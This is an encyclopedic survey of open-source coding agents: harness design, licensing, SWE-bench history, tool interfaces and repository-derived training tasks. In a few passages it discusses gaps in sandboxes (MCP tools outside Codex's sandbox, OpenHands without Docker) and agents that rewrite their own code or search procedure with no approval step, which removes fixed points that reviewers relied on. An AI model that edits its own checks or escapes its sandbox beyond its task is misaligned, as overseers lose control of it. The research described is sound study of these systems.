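# Open-source coding agents: community development, shared benchmarks and safety review

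## What makes a coding agent open source

A coding agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop, where the model reads and edits source code, runs commands and receives the results. The software around the model is called the harness, or "scaffold" in many research papers. It builds the prompts, carries out the commands and enforces limits on them. A coding agent is open source if its developers have published the harness code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Examples include OpenHands, Aider and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

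The definition does not cover the model, which causes most of the confusion about the term. Many people run an open harness on a model whose vendor keeps the parameters and provides access only over the internet.

### One bug, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a small Python library for dates is kept in a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of every change to them. A user files an issue (a public bug report) because the function `is_leap` returns "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year. A developer with a copy of the repository on a laptop starts an agent and pastes in the report.

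In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes what happens next inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing instructions for the particular model, definitions of the available tools (one of them runs shell commands), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for approval, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. It adds the bug report last, then sends the prompt to the model.

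The reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here the first tool call would probably be a search for `is_leap`. The harness runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back. The next call opens the file the search found, and the bug is clear there. The function checks only that the year is divisible by 4 and omits the rule that a century year must also be divisible by 400.

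A good run would now add a test, a few lines of code that call the function and compare its answer with the right one. The test fails on 1900, so the agent has reproduced the bug. Then comes the edit. The line-by-line difference between the old file and the new one is a patch. With the patch in place the harness runs the project's whole collection of tests, and if the edit has broken something elsewhere, the error message goes into the prompt and the loop goes round again. Once the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, the turn is over. The developer reads the patch and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept, send back or refuse. (Some agents open the pull request themselves.)

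Codex does not store the conversation on OpenAI's servers between these steps. As Bolin explains, it resends the entire history each time, so if every step adds about the same amount of text, the total sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, so the server can cache and reuse its earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model grows only roughly linearly. Caching does not extend the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call. When a conversation grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that.

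### Harness, model and sandbox

Throughout, the model only took in text and put out text, while the harness did the searching, editing and testing. A harness can be small. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team, which runs the best-known benchmark for such agents, reported that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on one version of the benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHands*, reduce the design to a single function that takes the history of actions and observations (what the agent did and what came back) and returns the next action. A separate component then executes that action.

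A coding agent's harness and model are separable in principle but are often developed together. Codex's repository holds instruction files for specific models. In *Codex now generally available*, OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5-Codex for the open-source harness behind Codex CLI and tuned the harness's prompt, tools and loop for the model. The licence lets anyone copy that harness, but it doesn't guarantee that the harness will work as well with another model.

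The harness also contains most of the limits on an agent's actions. The most basic is the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what the agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the operating system confines the agent by default, typically to the project folder, and network access is off. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenHands, by Wang and colleagues, instead starts a fresh Docker container, a sealed-off miniature operating system, for each session and makes only a chosen workspace folder visible inside it.

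Neither arrangement covers everything that people might assume. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool but not to tools that a user connects through MCP, a common standard for plugging outside services into an agent. Those tools have to supply their own protection. OpenHands has changed since 2024, and its current browser workspace, *Agent Canvas*, can be installed with or without Docker. The installation notes warn that without Docker, the agent has full access to the user's files. Whether an agent has a sandbox can therefore depend on how the user installed it.

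### The layers that can be open

Openness in this field comes in layers, and a project can publish any of them while withholding the rest.

Whether an agent meets the definition above depends on its harness code. All three permissions in the definition matter, including permission to redistribute. For example, Kilo Code is a modified copy of Roo Code, which itself began as a modified copy of Cline. OpenHands' *Top 7 Self-Hosted and Open-Source AI Coding Agents in 2026* reports that Roo Code's repository was archived in May 2026, and still lists Kilo Code among its recommended agents. If Roo Code's licence had allowed people only to read the code or modify it privately, no one could have published a successor.

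The next layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its output. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, which lets them run it without the developer's servers and train it further. They can't tell from the weights alone what the model was trained on. For that they need the training data, which developers release much less often. This matters for coding agents because benchmark tasks come largely from public repositories, so a model may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. Without the data, outsiders can only look for indirect signs of it.

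Recorded runs are a fourth layer. They log what an agent read, ran and changed while producing its patch, which lets others see whether a fix came from sensible debugging or a lucky guess. Even a user's own logs may be incomplete. When Codex calls an OpenAI model, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. The server also supplies the system message, the highest-priority part of the prompt. A user can therefore read every line of the harness and still not see everything the model received or produced.

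The last layer is the benchmark, which consists of the tasks, the tests that grade the agent's work and the software that runs the grading. Open and closed agents can both be tested on either open or closed benchmarks, so a benchmark's openness affects whether outsiders can check a score, not whether the agent is open.

### Hard cases

An open harness that calls a closed model meets the definition. This arrangement is common, and calling it open source is fair as long as the term refers only to the harness. Developers can check which files the agent opens, what it sends out and which commands need approval, but they can't inspect the model that chooses those commands, and its owner can change or retire it. OpenHands' own marketing guide cautions that self-hosting the agent does not by itself keep prompts, code or logs in-house.

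Vendors' command-line clients are harder to classify. According to OpenAI's notes in the code repository, Codex CLI is released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Only parts of Codex are open source, however. OpenAI's *Open Source* page lists the command-line client, the developer kit and the app server as open, but not the editor extension or the web version. Users can connect the client to any server that implements the same programming interface, so InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as independent of any one model. The client therefore qualifies as open source, although OpenAI designed it around its own models.

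An open-source licence for a coding agent's client does not guarantee access to the model behind it, as Gemini CLI shows. In its 2025 *Gemini CLI* announcement, Google described the client as fully open source under Apache 2.0 and invited developers to inspect its security for themselves. Willison, a programmer who had early access, noted that Codex was also open source, while Anthropic's Claude Code was not. In May 2026 Google announced that from 18 June the client would stop serving free users and subscribers to its consumer plans. Enterprise licences and paid API keys would continue to work, as Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported. The replacement, Antigravity CLI, is proprietary, according to FOSS Force (2026). Google's GitHub page lists the old client's code as public and describes it as open source. Everyone's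 rights in the code were unchanged, but free users and consumer subscribers lost access to the model through the client.

OpenHands raises a different problem because it uses two licences. Its core carries the MIT licence, another permissive one. While the project kept its code in a single repository, that repository also had an enterprise directory with the server software behind the company's hosted product. OpenHands stated there, "This is NOT an open source license." Use beyond 30 days in a calendar year required a commercial agreement. The PolyForm Project's *PolyForm Free Trial License 1.0.0*, which governed the directory, permits changes for allowed purposes but forbids passing copies on. The enterprise code therefore fails the definition of open source, even though anyone could read it.

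When the hosted product ran, some enterprise components replaced their counterparts in the core, so a person who had studied only the MIT code had not studied all the code that the hosted service executed. The developers have since split the project up, and OpenHands' *Introduction* advises users to check each repository's licence. According to OpenHands' *Enterprise vs. Open Source* comparison, both versions have the full range of agent functions, but only the paid one still has multi-user access control, spending limits and centralised logging of conversations. An organisation would want these features if it had to answer for what its agents did.

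The most open setup in common use combines an open harness with an open-weight model running on the user's own computer. OpenCode, Aider, Goose and Cline can all work this way, using programs such as Ollama to run the model locally. This setup requires suitable hardware and usually reduces quality. According to OpenHands' guide, larger models generally need a graphics processor to respond at a usable speed, and small local models are weaker at complex reasoning. Even with this setup, the model's training data is typically unavailable.

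| Case | What an outsider can inspect | What an outsider can change | Does it run offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open harness, closed model | Harness code and the requests it sends | Harness; choice of model | No |
| Codex CLI with an OpenAI model | Client code; only a summary of the model's reasoning | Client; the server it calls | Only after a switch to a local model |
| Gemini CLI with a Gemini model | Client code | Client | No |
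| OpenHands core with the former enterprise directory | Both sets of code | Core freely; enterprise code within the trial terms, with no right to share copies | Core yes, with a local model |
| Open harness, local open-weight model | Harness code and weights, seldom training data | Both | Yes |

The same harness can appear in the first row and the last. OpenHands is the same software under the same licence whether its model is hosted or local, but the two setups differ in nearly everything a security officer would ask about. It seems best to use "open source" only for the harness, and to state the model and where it runs whenever they matter.

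### Where the field came from

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released the SWE-bench benchmark in October 2023, before the agents appeared. It consists of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories, and a system passes a task if its patch makes the project's tests succeed. For comparison, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) cites figures showing that the best system before Devin resolved 1.96% of the issues, or 4.80% when told which files to edit.

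Wu's company, Cognition, announced Devin on 12 March 2024. Devin had a shell, an editor and a browser inside a sandbox, and one demonstration showed it working on a real bug in the logarithm code of sympy, a Python algebra system. Much as in the leap-year example, it set up the project, reproduced the bug, wrote a fix and tested it. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of the benchmark without help. Outsiders could not examine how it did this because the code was not public, and would-be users had to join a waiting list.

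The SWE-bench team's chronology dates SWE-agent, an open-source agent from the same research group, to March 2024, the same month as Devin. SWE-agent, whose harness anyone could download, scored 12.47%, about level with Devin, a closed product. On a sample of about 570 tasks, chance alone moves a score like Devin's by more than a percentage point in either direction, so the 1.4-point gap between the two is too small to establish which was better.

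OpenDevin began that same spring and was named after Devin, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge was the initial inspiration. By the time of their paper, they had renamed the project OpenHands and counted more than 188 contributors. They adapted their file-editing tools from SWE-agent and from Aider, a command-line programming assistant that Paul Gauthier created in 2023, before Devin or SWE-agent existed.

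## How the main open agents work

The editing tools that OpenHands borrowed from SWE-agent came from an experiment. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and varied only the commands it could use, and the choice of commands mattered a great deal. Within months another group had dropped the loop and scored higher, and by July 2025 the SWE-agent team had dropped most of its own commands. These designs differ mainly in how much software surrounds the model and which decisions they leave to it. The models behind the 2024 scores below are long out of date, but the scores still allow rough comparisons between designs of the same period.

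### SWE-agent: commands designed for a model

Programmers usually give a computer typed commands through a shell. Shell commands can have dozens of options and may print thousands of lines. Yang and colleagues found that models using the shell wasted steps listing one folder after another and got no warning when an edit went wrong. So they put a small set of simpler commands on top of the shell, and they call these commands and the format of the replies an agent-computer interface.

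Three of the commands search for file names or for text inside files. If a search finds more than 50 results, the harness returns none of them and suggests a more specific search. Another command opens a file in a window of 100 numbered lines and shows how many lines lie above and below. To edit the file, the model gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text. The harness checks each edit with a linter, a program that finds mistakes such as a missing bracket without running the code. If the linter finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit, shows the model the error and asks it to try again. Otherwise, the edit takes effect and the window shows the new version. The harness also shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each.

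Yang and colleagues removed or altered the parts one at a time to see which mattered, a method known as ablation. They ran each version with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes.

| Version of the interface | Resolve rate (2024, GPT-4 Turbo) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Editing without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
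| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| Plain shell, without one | 7.3% |

Surprisingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many editors do for people, than with no search commands. The model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or context window. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that an interface that suits people may not suit a model.

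The smaller differences are less reliable, because three percentage points on this benchmark is nine tasks, and the same agent often solved different tasks from one run to the next. Removing the edit command reduced the number of solved tasks by 23, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points is over a plain shell baseline that lacked the worked example SWE-agent had. With the example in both prompts, the gain is 7 points.

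The run records help explain why editing mattered so much. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Failed runs were on average longer and more expensive than successful ones.

### Agentless: a fixed sequence

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave this tendency of errors to compound as one reason for doing without the loop in *Agentless*. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, and an early mistake affected everything after it. In Agentless, ordinary code controls the order of the steps, and the model only responds to the prompt at each one. Agentless is therefore not quite a coding agent by the definition used here, although its developers tested it against agents and published its code in the same way.

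The program first narrows down where the fault is. It shows the model the bug report and the tree of file names, and asks which files look suspicious. A separate search compares the report with pieces of the code by numerical similarity, and the program combines the two lists and keeps the top three files. The model then sees only the names of the classes and functions in those files, not the code inside them. For the leap-year bug, it would presumably pick out `is_leap`. The program then shows the model the full code of the chosen parts and asks four times for the exact places to edit, because the answers vary.

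The model writes 10 repairs for each of the four answers, or 40 candidate patches per bug. Each patch consists of a passage to find and its replacement, so the model never has to copy out a whole file.

Choosing among the 40 takes up the rest of the program:

1. It runs the project's existing tests on every candidate and keeps those that break the fewest. Before this the model has removed any tests that a correct fix might legitimately change.
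2. It runs a new test, written by the model, that should fail on the old code and pass on repaired code. Candidates that fail it drop out, unless all of them fail, in which case the program ignores the test.
3. It strips out differences in spacing and comments and submits the patch that occurs most often.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32.00%) at an average of $0.70 each. That was the best result among open systems at the time, though the best closed product reached 43.00%. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 23.00% at an average of $1.62 and used more than six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Because the models differ, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Still, the result cast some doubt on the idea that autonomy was what made agents work. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o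 and o1.

The weak point was the new test. The model produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' own fix. The other 119 would have failed a correct answer. Some bug reports don't contain enough information to write a proper test. A fixed order also has a drawback, because no later stage can go back for the right file if the first shortlist misses it. Agentless's final patches covered the right files in 69.7% of tasks.

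### OpenHands: code as action, and a log of everything

OpenHands kept the loop but let the model do more in a single turn. In the original design, an action is a piece of code, such as a shell command, some Python, or an instruction to a web browser. A model that needs to rename a function in forty files can write one short script instead of making forty edits. Wang and colleagues also supplied a small library of ready-made functions. They included a function only if a model could not easily write it itself, or if the function called another model, for example to transcribe speech.

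Every action and result goes into an event stream, a chronological record that also includes the user's messages. A small server inside the Docker container receives each action and passes it to a shell, a Python session or a browser. An agent can also use an action to hand a subtask to another agent, so a general coding agent can give long web research to one built for browsing.

By 2025 this design was causing trouble. In *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), the developers describe how the agent and its container ran as separate processes, so one could crash while the other kept running, corrupting the session. They had later added support for running without a container, using duplicate versions of the same tools. The settings had grown to more than 140 fields and 2,800 lines of code, and two runs with identical settings could still behave slightly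 differently.

The redesign split the agent into four packages: the core, the tools, the workspaces in which commands run, and a server for remote use. A developer can replace any of them, or add a tool or a routine for choosing between models, without editing the core. The descriptions of the agent, its tools and its model can't change once a conversation begins. Everything that changes is stored in one object, which includes a log that the software can add to but never rewrite. After a crash, the program reads the log and resumes from the last step. Rebuilding the state took about 19 milliseconds for the longest conversation the developers measured, which had 358 events.

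The developers ran the old and new versions of OpenHands side by side for 15 days on real users' work. Failures caused by OpenHands' own software fell from 78 to 30 per thousand conversations, mostly because the new version no longer sends messages between separate processes. These figures measure reliability, not how many problems the agent solves. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for clarity and fairness, both versions scored 68.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. With Sonnet 4.5, the new version scored 72.8% and the old one 64.6%. The developers attribute the difference to the new version's support for the model's extended thinking (long reasoning before an answer), which would have been hard to add to the old code. The new version runs outside a container by default.

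### mini-SWE-agent and the minimal loop

While OpenHands was reorganising its parts, the SWE-agent team was deleting theirs. Their mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line harness that scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, gives the model a shell and nothing else. The whole design fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, task]
while steps and money remain:
    reply = model(history)
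    add reply to history
    if reply says the work is finished:
        return the changes made to the code
    output = run_in_shell(command in reply)
    add output to history
return the changes made so far
```

Real code must also handle replies that contain no valid command and commands that never finish, but not much else. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by the same team (Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues), presents a working version in about 60 lines.

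Two choices keep it this small. First, each command runs as a new process, so only changes to files carry over. If the model moves to another folder, it has to do so again in its next command. This design lets developers run everything inside a container by changing one function call. Second, the history only ever grows, so the log a developer reads afterwards is exactly what the model received. That makes failed runs easier to understand and successful ones easier to use as training data.

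On the *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the developers explain that much of SWE-agent's special interface became unnecessary as models improved. They report that this small harness scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, and they now recommend it as the default. SWE-agent remains for people who want to experiment with tools or ways of handling the history.

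Their explanation is plausible. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved far fewer tasks when limited to a plain shell, whereas later models handle one well. But the 2024 ablations and the 2025 scores come from different task sets as well as different models, so they can't be compared directly. Testing the explanation properly would require comparing harnesses on the same model and tasks. The small harness has also changed. According to SWE-bench's leaderboard notes, version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses formal tool calls, and scores from the two are not necessarily comparable.

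### What larger systems add to the loop

In a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the work of a harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, what happens next, which actions it can take, what the system stores, and how it checks and restrains the result. The minimal loop covers the first five in about a line each and mostly leaves checking to the model. Larger systems spend their extra code roughly where the following sketch does:

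```
candidates = []
repeat k times:
    start again from a clean copy of the project
    run the minimal loop, except that:
        if history is too long:
            history = shorten(history)
        if the model asks for a helper:
            output = run a new loop on the subtask
    add the resulting patch to candidates
return the candidate with the highest rank(task, candidate)
```

To shorten the context, SWE-agent reduces old output to a line regardless of what it contained, which takes little compute. OpenHands' current software instead has a model summarise older events once the history grows too long. The summary is added to the log as a new event, and the original events stay there even though the model no longer sees them in full. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues cite tests in which summarising cut costs by up to half without hurting performance. Any method of shortening the context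 risks dropping a detail that the agent needs many steps later. It also interferes with the caching that Bolin described for Codex, because a prompt with a rewritten beginning no longer matches the one before it.

Model output varies between runs, so making several attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 83% for p = 0.3 and k = 5. Real attempts are far from independent, since a model that misreads a bug report once will probably misread it again. A correct patch is also useful only if the system can identify it among the other attempts.

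Agentless chooses among candidate patches with tests and a majority vote. Other systems use a ranking model, which scores each patch based on the task, the patch itself and sometimes the record of the run that produced it. Developers can train this model on past runs with known outcomes. Unlike a vote, it can rank a rare correct answer above a common wrong one, but it can also give a high score to a patch that merely looks tidy. Because k attempts cost about k times as much as one, a benchmark score from a system that chooses among several attempts is not comparable with a score from a single run.

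Sub-agents are extra agent loops, each with its own history. In OpenHands' SDK, the parent agent starts them with a tool call and waits while they work in parallel. Each sub-agent uses the parent's model settings and workspace. The main benefit is that the parent's context stays uncluttered, since a sub-agent can read fifty files to find one function and return only the answer. But if that answer is wrong, the parent doesn't have the evidence that might have revealed the mistake.

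### Agents that rewrite their own tools or code

A coding agent edits software, and its harness is software, so it can in principle work on itself. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Live-SWE-agent* by adding instructions to mini-SWE-agent, leaving the loop and the model unchanged. The instructions allow the model to write its own tools, which are scripts that it saves and then runs like any other command. After each step, the harness adds a reminder to review the work so far and consider whether a new tool would help.

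Some of the resulting tools resemble those SWE-agent's designers wrote by hand. One edits a file and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace; the standard shell command would change nothing and still report success. Another searches code, skips irrelevant folders and stops at 20 matches. Others are for a single job, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form so the model can study a bug in how a program handles them.

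The model writes a new tool, uses it, and revises or abandons it, with no step that tests or approves it. The benchmark's tests check only the final patch. The tools don't persist after the task ends, though Xia and colleagues mention saving the useful ones as future work.

On SWE-bench Verified, the change raised the score for all four models tested, from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro. A smaller ablation suggests that most of the gain came from the reminder. On 50 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 resolved 62% without tool-making, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% after adding the reminder. That last gain is only six tasks, so its exact size is unreliable. The weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the same tasks because it did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

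A later run of Live-SWE-agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored higher, reaching 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a 24 November 2025 entry in the repository's news list. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, the paper reports 45.8% for Live-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent with the same model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes changes that last. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, substituted tests. They began with one simple agent that had a shell and an editing tool, and ran 80 rounds of the following procedure:

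1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a few benchmark tasks, and more of them if it does well.
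5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child agent doesn't have to beat its parent to be kept. Its score affects only how often it will become a parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to preserve changes that look useless at first but make a later improvement possible. A version of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse. The agents could not change the underlying model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the main experiment, or the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The experiments ran in sandboxes under human oversight.

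The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified tasks and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents added much the same features that human designers had, including better editing tools, handling of long contexts and a form of peer review for patches.

Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark's tasks, since the same benchmark both guided the search and measured its success. Xia and colleagues raise this objection and also criticize the cost, which they put at about $22,000 per run. Zhang and colleagues answer that the features also helped with other models and other benchmarks. On a set of 60 Verified tasks, Xia and colleagues report 65.0% for Live-SWE-agent and 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a gap of seven tasks. They took the Darwin Gödel Machine's figure from earlier work.

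Later systems change how the search is guided or let the system modify its own search procedure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), which makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. It scored 56.7% on the same 60 tasks. Hyperagents can modify the procedure it uses to make modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This removes one of the fixed parts that reviewers could rely on when checking the Darwin Gödel Machine.

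### Open agents in everyday use

The agents that programmers install in late 2026 mostly use the plain loop, but differ in where they run and how much they add to it. Codex CLI runs in the terminal, with the operating-system sandbox and automatic context shortening described earlier. OpenCode also runs in the terminal, but works with models from many vendors and runs the agent separately from its interface, so other programs can connect to the same session. It can also pass the model error reports from a programming language's checking tools, much as SWE-agent did with its linter. Cline began as an extension to the VS Code editor. It has one mode for planning and another for carrying out the plan, and by default it asks the user to approve each edit or command. Goose, which the payments company Block started, gets most of its abilities from MCP extensions. Pi is closest to mini-SWE-agent,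 with four basic tools for reading, writing, editing and running commands. Its developer argues in Conffab's *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) that exact control over the model's context gives better code, and that other harnesses make this very hard by inserting text the user doesn't see.

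## The argument for open development

Supporters of open development make several claims about coding agents. Published code lets other people reproduce a result and build on it. Many contributors improve an agent faster than one company's staff could. Universities and small firms can take part cheaply. Users can choose their model, keep their code in-house and avoid depending on one vendor. Outsiders can find faults that the developers missed. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

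### Reuse of published code

One chain of reuse began with SWE-bench, a set of tasks for testing agents. Researchers also needed tasks for training them, so Pan, Wang and colleagues built SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 training tasks, using SWE-bench's published scripts for extracting tasks from GitHub and checking that they work (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2024). They then had OpenHands attempt the tasks. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, and the French company Mistral later developed Devstral-Small, an open-weight model for coding agents. They generated its training examples by running OpenHands in SWE-Gym's environments (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, *Devstral*, 2025).

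However, Xingyao Wang and Graham Neubig co-wrote the OpenHands and SWE-Gym papers and are core contributors to Devstral, so the chain partly shows one group reusing its own work. Nebius, a cloud company in Amsterdam, is a better example of reuse by outsiders. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) modelled the automatic installation of software in *SWE-rebench* on Agentless, and Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent itself to do that job in *SWE-rebench V2*.

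Published code doesn't make everything reproducible. Rozière and colleagues name the exact version of OpenHands they used for testing, so anyone can rerun the evaluation. But they only outline the filters that selected their training examples, which makes the training much harder to repeat.

A common objection is that closed vendors can absorb open ideas and give nothing back. Permissive licences such as MIT allow this, and outsiders can't measure how often it happens. A stricter licence could require anyone who distributes a modified copy to publish the changes, but copyright doesn't cover ideas. Closed vendors do give some things back. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate its models, but it also published the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues later used those ratings to train a model that judges the clarity, difficulty and tests of new tasks. Yang,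 Lieret and colleagues (2025) used human ratings from the same source in *SWE-smith* to train a model that estimates difficulty. The original code also remains available to everyone after it is copied. An open project loses some of its lead, which matters mainly if it has to earn money from that lead.

### Who does the work

In 2024, Wang and colleagues counted more than 188 contributors to OpenHands, who had made over 2,100 contributions. In 2026, the project's contributor directory lists 523 people with at least one merged pull request across 42 repositories. The two counts use different methods, so they give only a rough idea of growth. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a total of over 1,600 contributors for five prominent open harnesses.

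These totals don't show how the work is divided. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data about open-source projects, lists 1,418 pull requests from 123 authors in *GitHub / All-Hands-AI / OpenHands issue stats*, an undated and possibly incomplete snapshot from OpenHands' earlier years. Of these, 180 came from Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. Eight people opened 833 of the other 1,238, or 67%. The OpenHands agent itself opened 97, more than all but four of the human contributors. Pull requests are a crude measure of work, since a corrected typo counts as much as a new feature, but a few contributors clearly opened most of them.

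At least five of those eight account names match people on OpenHands' staff page. According to OpenHands' community page, three of the project's first major contributors founded the company, which has raised over $20 million, mainly to pay developers and researchers to work on the project full-time. Most of that came from an $18.8 million round led by the investment firm Madrona. In *We’ve Just Raised $18.8M to Build the Open Standard*, OpenHands says that about a third of its engineers research agents and that all of this research goes into the open project.

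Company involvement is common in this field. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined 15 open frameworks for building agents and found that an average of 38.8% of contributors named a company on their GitHub profiles, though not necessarily the company that ran the project. Paid work released under an open licence is still available to everyone, and users can copy the project and continue it without its owner. OpenHands' community page acknowledges that duties to investors and to the community will sometimes conflict, and invites people to copy the project if the company lets them down, though the copy would not come with money for developers' salaries. The evidence fits a small paid core with many occasional helpers better than it fits a large group building an agent together.

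These figures don't show that more contributors make an agent improve faster, and contributions can also cause problems. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues recall that academics added many benchmarks to OpenHands, which brought heavy dependencies and frequent version conflicts into the main application. In GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026), maintainers ask how to find the important contributions among the unhelpful ones, some of which are low-quality AI output. Some maintainers now use AI to sort reports and spot duplicates.

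Popularity is even weaker evidence. OpenHands had about 85,000 GitHub stars in August 2026, but a star is only a bookmark that any user can add with a click. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* treats stars as a sign of awareness and merged contributions as a better sign of adoption. Neither stars nor merged contributions measure whether an agent's patches are correct.

### How a repository becomes a training environment

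Open projects also share the tasks on which developers train models to act as agents. Most users never see these tasks. The leap-year bug could become one of them as follows.

1. **Choose a change.** The developer finds a merged pull request that fixed `is_leap` and added a test for 1900, then separates the fix from the test.
2. **Rebuild the environment.** A container holds the library as it was before the fix, along with the versions of other packages that it needs.
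3. **Find the tests that separate broken from fixed code.** The test for 1900 should fail before the fix and pass after it. Tests for years such as 2023 and 2024 should pass both times, which guards against a repair that breaks something else.
4. **Run an agent.** It receives the bug report and the broken code, but neither the fix nor the hidden tests.
5. **Use the result.** The hidden tests grade the patch, and the developer trains a model on the outcome.

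The last step has two main forms. In the first, the developer keeps only the successful runs, often from a stronger "teacher" model, and trains another model to imitate them. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

A widely used method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, attempt i out of n gets the score

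A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

where r is the reward. If three of eight attempts pass, each success scores 5/8 and each failure −3/8, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A good training task is therefore one that the model solves some of the time, with tests that reward the right patches.

### Three ways to collect tasks

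Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym largely by hand. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python repositories but prepared working environments for only 11 of those repositories. Old software often needs old versions of other packages, and there is no universal way to install them. The work took about 200 hours of human labour and 10,000 hours of processor time.

In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues reverse the order by first getting a current version of a project working, with SWE-agent doing most of the installation, and then adding bugs. A model may rewrite a function badly, or a program may delete a condition, such as the century rule in `is_leap`. The researchers also combine bugs and undo old pull requests. Any change that breaks an existing test becomes a task, and a model writes the bug report. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories.

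SWE-rebench again uses real code changes but automates the work of turning them into tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests and filtered them down to roughly 153,400 candidates. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, revising them when they failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The 2025 release contained 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. A model also rated whether the tests were fair. It was right 67% of the time, only modestly better than the 56% expected from always giving the more common answer.

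The 2026 version has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, plus more than 120,000 with installation instructions but no ready-made containers. Other successors cover different kinds of work. *SETA* (2026) creates tasks for general work in a terminal, while *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) supplies 10,159 environments in which agents rebuild entire projects from a written specification.

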